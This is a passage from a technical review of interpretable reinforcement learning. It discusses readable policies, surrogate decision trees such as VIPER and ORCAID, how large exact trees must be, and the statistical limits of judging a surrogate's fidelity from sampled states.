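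### What doesn't depend on size

This argument does not apply to some properties. A proof that covers every finite problem also covers large ones, provided its assumptions still hold. The tie in cell (1, 1) is a counterexample to the general claim that a comparison of consequences gives the reason for an action, and it remains one whatever happens in larger problems.

A larger state space doesn't by itself make a sampled estimate of average agreement less precise. If a surrogate agrees with the agent in 950 of 1,000 independently drawn states, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, whether the problem has a million states or a trillion. But the sample can't establish that the surrogate matches the agent in every state, and the larger problem leaves far more states unchecked.

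The argument also does not fully apply to a readable policy. The policy is its own explanation, so the explanation stays faithful at any size, though it can become too long to read.

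## The case for agents whose own policy can be read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people who need to understand a model should build one they can read and let it make the decisions. She thus rejected an assumption shared by both sides of the dispute over small tests, that an agent and its explanation are separate. When the model is its own explanation, there is no gap between the two, whatever the size of the problem.

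### Rudin's argument

Rudin was writing about courts and hospitals, but her reasoning also applies to agents. An after-the-fact explanation is a second model that copies most of the first one's behavior. If the copy were perfect, people could use it and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell where. Anyone looking for a fault also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

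Surrogates for reinforcement-learning agents are approximations too. Milani and colleagues add that a surrogate learns only from the states and actions in the recorded runs, so it may be unreliable in new situations.

Rudin's claim that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" is too strong, since the seven-leaf tree matches the grid agent in all 16 states. But the tree supports the rest of her argument, because it could replace the agent. If the tree chose the moves, its tests would be the reasons for them, and it would not matter which of the two grid agents it resembled.

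Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different features. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, and most don't use race explicitly. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. She thinks the news organization ProPublica may have been misled in this way when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts, of depending on race.

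### Writing the policy as a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to find a policy that is a short computer program. They tried it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. The method works as follows:

1. A person writes a sketch, which is a template for the program with gaps in it. The racing sketch allows "if, then, else" choices between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller responds to how far a reading is from its target, the sum of its recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The sketch leaves the conditions and constants open.
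2. A neural network learns to drive by reinforcement learning.
3. The method records the network's driving and looks for programs that give similar outputs, trying shorter templates first. It starts from the one that earns the highest reward when it drives.
4. The current program drives a lap. For each moment of the lap, the network supplies the action it would have taken, and the method adds these examples to the record.
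5. The method compares programs with a similar structure and keeps the one with the smallest distance from the network:

distance = Σ |program's action − network's action|, summed over the record

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reward stops improving. Step 4 is necessary because an unfinished program may steer toward a wall. The network never does this, so its laps contain no examples of how to recover. When either step 4 or the sketch was left out, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could complete the race.

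The acceleration program it found for one track uses only two of the 29 sensors. The program targets an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the center line and 0.40 otherwise. Verma and colleagues used standard verification software to prove limits on the program's outputs, but they knew of no software that could do this for their neural network in a reasonable time.

The program was slower than the network. It took 62 seconds a lap on the easier of two tracks and 159 on the harder one, while the network took 54 and 110. But on four tracks new to both, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one.

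This method uses the network only as a guide, so the program doesn't have to be faithful to it. Bewley's warning against judging a surrogate by its return doesn't apply either, because a readable policy has to act well and return measures how well it acts.

### Learning a tree directly

Imitating a network has a disadvantage even when the copy will replace it. The network may have learned a complicated policy where a simple one would have done, and the copy then inherits the complications. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, avoid this by training the agent on an enlarged Markov decision process, in which testing a feature is itself an action:

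- Each state includes two extra numbers per feature, the lowest and highest values the feature could still have given the tests so far. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, these bounds start at 0 and 1.
- The agent has extra actions that compare one feature with one value. Such a test tightens a bound and costs a small penalty, and nothing else changes.
- An ordinary action, such as Up, has its usual effect and resets the bounds.

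The agent must choose its action from the bounds alone, without seeing the features. Its policy must therefore be a decision tree, in which each test is a branch and each ordinary action is a leaf. This means a neural network can learn the policy, and a simple procedure can then extract the tree. The procedure starts from the widest bounds, looks up the network's choice, and follows both outcomes of every test until it reaches the leaves. The resulting tree is exactly the policy the network learned.

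On the 4-by-4 grid, the best tree under this scheme has a single test, which sends the agent Right if it is in the top row and Up otherwise. This tree reaches the goal as quickly as the original agent from every cell, and it needs two leaves on a grid of any size. The seven-leaf tree makes two or three tests per move, so its total penalty would be larger. A surrogate for the original agent needs more leaves as the grid grows because it has to reproduce the diagonal, which a policy that only has to reach the goal can leave out.

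Topin and colleagues found the same effect in PrereqWorld, a task in which making one item may require making others first. They compared their method with VIPER, which fits a tree to a trained agent's choices. With seven types of item, both methods produced trees that earned the best possible return, but the trees from their method had an average depth of about four tests, compared with six for VIPER's. The gap widened as they added items. Even their largest version was a small problem, with ten items and therefore 1,024 states.

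They also tested what happens when the tree must be shallow. In a driving task, two of the three lanes have potholes but give slightly more reward per unit of distance than the safe lane. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, the direct method learned to use the safe lane. VIPER still trained the tree to imitate an expert that it couldn't copy at that depth, and the tree got less reward.

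### Scores on larger problems

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared readable policies across many more tasks. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate existing neural agents. The small policies included linear formulas, decision trees with up to 128 nodes, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. They then translated the policies into plain Python with every operation written out. They used the size of this code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and its running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action.

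On classic control exercises, the small policies almost always matched their neural experts. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. Some fairly small policies still solved Pong, where 20 numbers, or features, describe the state, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 features, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of features was the best predictor of how large a good policy would be or how slowly it would run.

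Four of the same researchers had been more optimistic in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they reported that their tree programs matched the networks they imitated. The failure on Seaquest doesn't rule out a readable policy that can play it, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, and all of them came from imitation.

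Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average returns of the trees and of the networks they imitate, with the number of state features from Kohler and colleagues:

| Task | Features | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −102 | −101 |
| CartPole | 4 | 488 | 500 |
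| LunarLander | 8 | 233 | 149 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees perform about as well as the network on the first four tasks, but earn only 56% of its return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves causes the gap. Whether the trees succeed on HalfCheetah also depends on the standard, because Kohler and colleagues counted the task as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of what this network earned.

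Newer methods have language models write the policy. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave a language model a list of the objects on an Atari screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities. The model wrote a Python program to play the game, then revised it using a record of its play, for up to 20 episodes. The best programs scored higher than PPO, a standard method for training neural policies, on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. PPO trained for 20 million steps, while most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps of play.

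The revisions are often easy to follow. One Pong program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height, and the paddle arrived late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and allowed a smaller error. The score rose from −8 to +18.

These results weaken the idea that many features rule out a readable policy. Kohler and colleagues' version of Space Invaders describes the game with 188 numbers, slightly more than Seaquest. A tree that tests one number at a time may need separate branches for each bullet, but a program can apply one rule to every bullet. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode in each run, not the average. The language model's training data also probably included text about these famous games, and the model may do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

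*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu et al., 2026) also reports performance comparable to PPO for programmatic policies on two standard control tasks. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) reports that a system by Weng, in which a coding agent revises rule-based controllers, has achieved scores competitive with PPO.

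### Is lost performance inevitable?

A readable policy can perform worse, as it does on HalfCheetah, but Rudin calls it a myth that this must happen. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. She also cites a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

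Her evidence mostly concerns data with meaningful features, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. For agents, the evidence is mixed. The TORCS program was slower on familiar tracks but far more reliable on new ones, and the LunarLander tree scored higher than its teacher. But the trees lost about half the return on the two running and walking robots.

### Who supplies the features?

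A readable policy also needs features that a person can understand. For their Atari results, Ahmed and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues both relied on software that turns each frame into a list of objects. The TORCS program from Verma and colleagues receives sensor readings, and they left images for future work.

*ReShap* builds surrogate trees for LunarLander that test position, velocity, angle and leg contact, but its trees for Atari test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, labeled F₁ to F₁₆. Even if an Atari tree chose the actions itself, knowing that F₇ was below some threshold wouldn't tell a reader much.

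A person can check an object detector separately by looking at a frame to see whether the ball is where the detector puts it. But the detector's list of objects may also leave out something important, and the policy can't respond to anything missing from the list. If a neural network produces the list, part of the agent is still unreadable, and we still have to ask whether explanations of that part are faithful.

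### Readable in form, too long to read

A policy made entirely of simple rules can still be hard to understand if it has too many of them. Ringer and Tokic say that trees extracted from networks are often too large for people to understand reliably. They prune the trees by removing branches and rerunning the policy to see how much return it loses. On one version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237 and a tree with 32 leaves scored 206, still above the 200 that counts as solved. However, a tree with 126 leaves scored only 164. Returns varied so much between episodes that these differences are hard to interpret.

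*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns programs for scheduling tasks and limits them to a depth of four because large programs are hard to understand. Deeper programs can perform better, so the limit may reduce performance. Researchers who do accept a large tree may not show it. For example, the trees printed in *ReShap* are only three levels deep, but its reported scores come from the full trees.

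There is a mathematical reply for one type of problem. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, studied mazes with k obstacles in a space of d dimensions. They proved that some decision tree with a linear formula at each branch is an optimal policy and has a depth of

O(log k + 2ᵈ)

The depth therefore grows at most in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ. In a flat maze, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a fixed number of levels. But 2ᵈ passes a million at 20 dimensions, so the guarantee helps little when there are many features. Depth is also only the length of the longest route through the tree, and a tree 20 levels deep can have more than a million leaves. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

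Programs can be more compact than trees, but they grow too. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng describes policies that a coding agent maintains as code, and defines the result as a system that includes the policy, a state representation, tests, experiment records and memory. To understand how the system acts, a reader would need at least the policy, the state representation and any memory the policy uses.

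### What is left of the transfer question

Rudin's view answers the question about faithfulness for anyone who is free to choose the agent, because the policy a person reads is the same one that selects the agent's actions, even in states nobody has visited. It is still uncertain whether a policy can be both good enough and short enough, but that is easier to test than faithfulness. Researchers can estimate a policy's return by running it, and they can count its leaves or lines without listing any states.

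This view is much less useful to someone who has to explain an existing network. A readable policy trained to replace that network would explain only itself. Copying the network closely enough to explain it would bring back the problems of surrogates.

A reader can also understand a rule without seeing all of its consequences. The second grid agent's rule is to go Right if x is less than the smaller of y and 3. The rule is completely readable, but a reader could easily miss that the agent gets stuck on a 5-by-5 grid. In a more realistic case from Ahmed and colleagues, the language model writes a list of readable terms for a simulated robot, and a search finds the weights that turn them into movements. Their controller for Humanoid, a two-legged robot, earned a return of 473. The reward for staying upright was 512, so the other parts of the score lowered the total. When they ran the controller,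 the robot typically ended up 0.44 meters behind where it started.

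## How large a faithful surrogate becomes

The seven-leaf tree for the 4-by-4 grid is exact and easy to read. An exact tree still exists for a larger grid, but it is longer, and a tree too long to read doesn't explain much. Whether a surrogate can be both exact and short depends more on the features its tests can use than on the number of states.

### Why the grid tree needs 2n − 1 leaves

Suppose that each test in the tree compares either x or y with a number. Each test cuts the grid along a vertical or horizontal line, so every leaf covers a rectangle of cells. In an exact tree, the agent must take the same action in all the cells of a rectangle, which is hard to achieve near the diagonal:

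- The agent goes Up in the n diagonal cells, (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on. A rectangle that contains (i, i) and a later diagonal cell also contains (i, i + 1), where the agent goes Right. No leaf can cover two diagonal cells, so the tree needs at least n leaves for Up.
- The agent goes Right in the n − 1 cells just above the diagonal, (0, 1), (1, 2) and so on. A rectangle that contains (i, i + 1) and a later cell of this kind also contains (i + 1, i + 1), where the agent goes Up. The tree therefore needs at least n − 1 leaves for Right.

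The tree therefore needs at least 2n − 1 leaves, and that many are enough. It can first identify the column, then use one leaf for the last column and two for each of the others. That makes seven leaves for n = 4 and 199 for n = 100.

Every cell in this proof is on the agent's route from the bottom-left corner to the goal, so a tree that only had to match the agent on that route would need just as many leaves.

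A reader can still follow any single decision in the 199-leaf tree, because it takes at most eight tests, but the overall pattern is much harder to see. A tree that can test x − y still needs only two leaves.

We could also accept some errors to get a shorter tree. On the 100-by-100 grid, a tree could group the columns into blocks of ten and give each block a single test on y. This tree has 20 leaves and can match the agent in 97.5% of cells. But all the errors are close to the diagonal, where the agent spends its time, and the tree is wrong in 90 of the 199 cells on the route from the corner.

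### A policy with no short tree

Other policies need much larger trees. Suppose a door is open when an odd number of k switches are on, and the agent pushes the door if it is open and waits otherwise. Flipping any one switch changes the correct action, so a leaf reached without testing every switch would give the same action to states that need different ones. An exact tree therefore has to test all k switches on the path to each leaf. Each leaf then covers one state, and the tree has 2ᵏ leaves, which is eight for three switches and 1,048,576 for 20.

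This tree is as large as a table listing every state. Allowing errors hardly shrinks it, because a leaf whose path skips even one switch is right in exactly half of its states. But a tree that can test whether an odd number of switches are on needs only two leaves.

The number of states doesn't explain the difference. The 40 lamps added to the grid earlier created far more states than 20 switches do, but added no leaves.

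### Exact trees for engineered controllers

Real policies fall between these extremes. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, built exact trees for ten controllers, which are policies that engineers compute with formal methods rather than train. The software rounds continuous quantities to a finite list of states, so a tree can be checked against every state. In some states a controller allows several safe actions, and the tree has to reproduce all of them.

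The table shows five of the ten. The last column is for trees that can also use linear tests, which compare a weighted sum of several features with a number.

| Controller | States | Leaves, one feature per test | Leaves, linear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 8,649 | 67 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 374 |
| Power converter | 593,089 | 136 | 70 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | 407,523 |
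| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 4,477 |

The traffic controller has almost eight times as many states as the aircraft controller, but its tree has about one-seventieth as many leaves. Linear tests shrink the heating tree by more than 99%, but the aircraft tree by only 11%.

Each count shows that a tree of that size exists, but a shorter one may exist too. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so the software chooses one test at a time without revising earlier choices. The 2n − 1 result for the grid is stronger because it rules out every shorter tree of that type.

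Changing the policy can also shorten the tree. When Ashok and colleagues let the tree keep just one of the safe actions in each state, the heating tree fell to four leaves and used only two of the ten room temperatures. The cruise-control tree fell to two leaves, but Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain in *dtControl 2.0* that this version only slows the car to its minimum speed. It never hits the car in front, but it would be a poor explanation of the original controller because it doesn't try to stay close to that car, which was the controller's second goal.

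The 2021 paper also gives a tree for cruise control that keeps every allowed action and has only 11 nodes (five tests and six leaves). It is this small because an expert took its tests from the equations of motion. The tree was clear enough to expose a bug in the model of the car.

### VIPER

Without a complete list of states, researchers fit surrogates to recorded play instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the method with which Topin and colleagues compared their own. It works as follows:

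1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state with the action the network took.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the record, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be more costly.
3. It fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The tree plays. VIPER records the states that the tree reaches, labels each one with the action the network would have taken, and adds them to the record.
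5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 adds examples of how to recover from mistakes, as in the car-racing method of Verma and colleagues. The weight of a state in step 2 is

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network's policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. The weight is the expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action in s.

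On the 4-by-4 grid, this weight is zero in most cells, because Up and Right both bring the agent one step closer to the goal. It is positive only in the six cells where a wrong move hits the wall, three in the top row and three in the right-hand column. The two-leaf tree described earlier (Right in the top row, Up elsewhere) is correct in all six, but on a 100-by-100 grid it chooses a different action from the agent in 4,851 of the 9,999 cells where the agent acts. VIPER's weighting can therefore produce short trees partly by not copying choices that don't affect the return. That is sensible for a tree that will replace the network, but a drawback for one meant to explain it.

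Bastani and colleagues chose the weighting because the number of mistakes a policy makes can be a poor measure of its performance. They constructed a problem where one policy disagrees with the expert at a single step and receives no reward, while another disagrees at almost every step and receives nearly the maximum.

Their main goal was to get policies that software can verify. The sizes and scores they reported were:

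| Task | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees earned the maximum score. On Atari Pong, the last point required the largest increase in tree size. VIPER's smallest tree that scored 0 had 31 nodes and the smallest that scored 20 had 127, but the one that scored 21 had 769. DAGGER, an older imitation method that doesn't weight the states, needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

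Bastani and colleagues compared scores and did not report how often the tree and the network chose the same action. A tree can score well and still behave differently from the network. The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 games, but verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, and the software then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

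The HalfCheetah tree is too large to read as a whole, and its longest route must have at least 13 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes a deep tree as explainable in the sense that a computer can always list the tests that led to an action, but notes that people can't work through the tree themselves. More recently, Ringer and Tokic's smaller trees performed much worse than their network on the same task, although that network was about twice as good as the one VIPER copied.

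### Surrogates for Atari games

In VIPER's Atari Pong experiment, the network took images as input, but the decision tree took a short list of positions and velocities. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, produced such lists automatically for 13 games. Their software treats the most common color in a frame as the background, groups neighboring pixels of the same color into objects, and records each object's appearance, position and velocity. Using these features, they fitted a decision tree to the play of agents trained with Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning method.

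They trained the tree on 25 games that began with 0 to 24 idle moves and tested it on five that began with 25 to 29. In a second version, called sticky actions, the game ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated the previous action, which made the play more varied. The table shows how often the tree chose the agent's action in the test games:

| Game | Ordinary play | Sticky actions |
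|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Demon Attack | 67.8% | 64.6% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% |

In ordinary play, agreement was at least 90% in 11 of the 13 games. The exceptions were Demon Attack and Boxing, which Sieusahai and Guzdial included because these games' sprites are too complicated for the software. In Boxing, for example, a moving arm keeps creating new shapes.

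Sieusahai and Guzdial suggest that the result in Boxing was also poor because no feature describes where one object is relative to another. The grid tree has the same problem when it can test x and y but not x − y. Sieusahai and Guzdial also give a proof that the list of sprites preserves all the information in a frame. If that is right, the tree had enough information to find the distance between the boxers, but only by combining many separate tests.

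They also checked whether the surrogate relied on the same sprites as the agent. When they altered the sprites that mattered most to a surrogate made of 100 trees, the agent changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pacman. This is some evidence that those sprites mattered to the agent too, but it would be stronger if they had also reported how often the agent changed its action when they altered less important sprites.

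Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report the size of any of their surrogate trees. They used a software library's default settings, which put no limit on a tree's growth. They show only the first three levels of the tree for Breakout and acknowledge that people may not find the trees interpretable in practice. Because the trees' sizes are unknown, their high agreement with the agent doesn't settle whether a surrogate can be both accurate and readable.

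### Rules for continuous actions

Continuous actions make ordinary trees even larger. If each leaf holds one fixed number, the tree can only approximate a smoothly changing steering angle in steps, and each step needs its own leaf. *ORCAID* (2026) uses rules of the form "if this condition holds, apply this formula." The condition combines linear tests with "and," "or" and "not," and the formula is a weighted sum of the features.

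To find the rules, the method records the network's play, groups similar states, and runs the network on slightly altered versions of those states to see which actions it outputs. It then builds a tree with linear tests, fits a formula in each leaf, merges neighboring leaves that can share a formula, and drops features that make little difference. Like VIPER, it also runs the surrogate and uses the network's outputs to correct it.

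For MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, one surrogate has two rules. With position x and velocity v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the car's acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else. These rules performed as well as the network.

The next table compares *ORCAID* with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older method whose rules also end in linear formulas but test one feature at a time. Size is the total count of numbers and conditions in a surrogate, and return is a percentage of the network's return.

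| Task | ORCAID size | ORCAID return | Tree size | Tree return | Cubist size | Cubist return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 24 | 98% | 185 | 99% | 49 | 97% |
| Pendulum | 59 | 92% | 1,625 | 93% | 250 | 95% |
| Inverted pendulum | 19 | 84% | 848 | 85% | 27 | 82% |
| Double pendulum | 146 | 103% | 4,147 | 5% | 1,595 | 69% |
| LunarLander | 316 | 90% | 4,099 | 39% | 1,161 | 88% |
| Reacher | 457 | 80% | 3,328 | 56% | 4,820 | 81% |
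| Swimmer | 62 | 90% | 2,384 | 95% | 2,761 | 101% |
| Hopper | 720 | 89% | 4,238 | 17% | 850 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,215 | 78% | 6,032 | 47% | 7,500 | 85% |

Of these three methods, *ORCAID* produced the smallest surrogate for every task, and on five tasks it was less than a tenth of the size of the ordinary tree. A fourth method, RuleFit, produced even smaller surrogates on six tasks, but it earned a lower return than *ORCAID* on all nine. Cubist's rules were more faithful than *ORCAID*'s on seven of the nine tasks, as measured by average squared error, including HalfCheetah (0.042 against 0.051) and Swimmer (0.036 against 0.059). On the double pendulum, the ordinary tree's error was only 0.042, but small deviations are enough to topple the pendulum, and the tree earned 5% of the network's return.

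Size still grows quickly on the harder tasks. For LunarLander, the surrogate in *ORCAID* earned 72% of the network's return at size 141 and 90% at size 316. Nearly doubling the size to 625 added only two percentage points. HalfCheetah was the largest problem in the study, with 17 features and six action values to set at each step. Its surrogate had 3,215 numbers and conditions, far too many to read as a single explanation.

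Linear tests also make each rule harder to read. One rule for Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, applies when a weighted sum of five angles and velocities is above 0.4. The rule is short, but it took an expert to interpret. The researchers picked out the features with the largest weights, displayed the robot in a matching position, and concluded that the rule covers moments when the robot is folded and pushing itself forward.

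### Who supplies the features

In all of these examples, the surrogate is short when someone has found features in which the policy is simple. This can be a lot of work. In *dtControl 2.0*, the expert can supply a template for a test, such as

d + (v₁ − v₂) × c₀ > c₁

where d is the distance to the car in front, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the two cars, and the software chooses c₀. The software can't find such formulas by trying every possible one, since there are infinitely many. Even in the switch problem, a program that didn't know which switches mattered would have 1,048,575 possible groups of 20 switches to check for an odd number.

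The work is greater when the agent sees images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Sieusahai and Guzdial wrote software that finds the objects, but they expect it to need extending for games with more varied graphics, such as StarCraft. They also think other domains, especially those involving language, will need their own conversion into features. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require a list of objects in safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model in those terms anyway. If a neural network supplies the features instead, as with the unnamed image features in *ReShap*, programmers have less to do, but the reader has to work out what the features mean.

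An extreme choice of feature can make any surrogate short. If one feature is the action that the network is about to choose, a tree that tests it needs only one leaf per action and is exact in every state of any problem, but it explains nothing. The number of leaves is therefore a fair measure of length only if the reader already understands the features. *ORCAID* partly allows for this by counting every number in a linear test, but the 769 nodes of VIPER's Pong tree don't include the software that turned each image into positions and velocities.

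## What agreement on sampled states shows

On a large problem, researchers can compare a surrogate with the agent only in a sample of states, so a fidelity of 99% is an estimate. They can calculate how uncertain the estimate is, but the calculation applies only to states drawn in the same way as the sample.

### What n agreeing states prove

Suppose a surrogate and an agent choose the same action in all n states of a random sample. If they really disagree in a share p of states, the probability of a sample with no disagreement is

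(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. After n agreeing states, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate of disagreement is at most about 3/n. The limit is 1% after 300 agreeing states and 0.01% after 30,000. As with the margin of error for average agreement, the total number of states doesn't matter.

The formula assumes that the sampled states are independent, but consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical. In *ReShap*, 1,000 episodes of MsPacman gave 173,506 recorded states for one agent. It is safer to count each episode as one draw. If a surrogate had no disagreements in 1,000 independent episodes, we could conclude that at most about 0.3% of episodes contain a disagreement.

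The surrogate must also be tested on states that were not in its training data. A tree with one leaf for every recorded state matches all of its training records but may be wrong on every other state. Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore tested their surrogate on separate games.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) builds on CAPS, an earlier method that summarizes an agent's policy as a graph of grouped states. CAPS uses a small sample of at most 500 time steps of play. Even if those steps were independent and the graph were right about all of them, it could still be wrong about 0.6% of states. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 states would be missing from such a sample about 61% of the time.

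### States that almost never come up

If the agent meets a region once in a million states, a sample of 10,000 states has about a 99% chance of missing it. A sample needs about three million states to have a 95% chance of including it. A surrogate can be wrong everywhere in that region and still have a visited-state fidelity of 99.9999%. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the agent enters the region in roughly one episode out of 1,000. Errors there may not matter in a game, but for a self-driving car they could occur in the moments before a crash.

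Researchers can also deliberately search for unusual behavior. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon et al., 2025) describes REACT, a method that starts the agent from many different states and scores each run. The score depends on how many different positions the agent visits, how much the run differs from the others, and how certain the agent is of its actions. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring start states, then alters and combines them to produce new ones. In grid worlds, the selected runs demonstrated the policy with significantly higher fidelity than random runs. In continuous control, REACT was most useful for agents at an early stage of training.

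The same kind of search could look for states where a surrogate and an agent disagree. A single such state would show that the surrogate isn't exact. But because the search targets unusual states, the share of them where the two disagree doesn't show how common disagreement is overall. For the same reason, the 3/n limit doesn't apply if the search finds no disagreements.

### A tree that is 99% right and never arrives

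In the 100-by-100 grid, what agreement shows depends heavily on which states are sampled. The agent goes Right if x is less than y and Up otherwise. Starting from the bottom-left corner, it acts in 198 of the 10,000 cells on its way to the goal.

One possible surrogate goes Up if x equals y and Right otherwise. It agrees with the agent in all 198 cells on the agent's route, so 1,000 recorded episodes would contain 198,000 agreements and no disagreements. But it goes Right everywhere below the diagonal, where the agent always goes Up, so it is wrong in 4,950 of the 10,000 cells.

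A tree can also have the opposite problem. In an example made up only to show this, a tree divides the grid into 25 strips of four columns, starting at columns a = 0, 4, 8, ..., 96. In each strip, it chooses Up if y is less than a + 2 and Right otherwise, so it has two leaves per strip and 50 in total.

The tree is wrong in four cells of each strip, or 100 cells in all, so it matches the agent in 99% of states. However, all the errors are next to the diagonal, where the agent spends its time. The tree matches the agent in only 124 of the 198 cells where the agent acts, or 63%.

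If the tree chooses the moves itself, it climbs to row 2, goes Right to column 4, climbs to row 6, and continues in this way. After 197 moves it reaches (99, 98), one cell below the goal. There it keeps choosing Right into the wall and never moves again. The tree never goes Up from row 98, so it gets stuck in the same place from every starting cell below the top row. It agrees with the agent in 99% of cells but reaches the goal from only 1% of them.

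The next table adds the two-leaf policy from earlier:

| Surrogate | Agreement, all states | Agreement, agent's route | Result from the bottom-left corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up if x = y, otherwise Right | 50.5% | 100% | Reaches the goal |
| 50-leaf tree | 99% | 63% | Gets stuck below the goal |
| Right in the top row, otherwise Up | 51.5% | 50.5% | Reaches the goal |

Each of the tree's 74 mistakes on the agent's route is harmless by itself, because Up and Right both lead closer to the goal from those cells. The mistake that ruins the trip is in (99, 98), a cell the agent never enters on its route, so a recording of its play from the corner could not reveal it.

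### How small errors add up

If a surrogate has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 90% chance of making no errors in 10 steps, but only about a 0.004% chance in 1,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of making no errors in 1,000 steps, it needs an error rate of about 0.01% per step. By the 3/n formula, showing that the rate is that low requires agreement on roughly 30,000 independently sampled states. A longer horizon can therefore require a larger sample even if the number of states in the problem stays the same.

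Errors often aren't independent in practice. One slip can take the surrogate into unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to slip again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share ε of the states the agent visits. Then

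extra cost ≤ T²ε

The chance that the surrogate makes a mistake during the episode is at most T × ε. After its first mistake, it could incur the full cost of 1 at each of at most T remaining steps. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

For 10 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit on extra cost is 1 out of a possible 10. For 1,000 steps at the same error rate, it is 10,000, which is more than the maximum possible cost of an episode, so the limit is uninformative. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10 over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be 0.001% or lower.

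Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) improved on this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, DAGGER, also trains the surrogate on states from its own path, as VIPER does. Let ε now be the error rate on the surrogate's own path, and let u be the most that one mistake can cost if the agent takes over immediately afterward. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε

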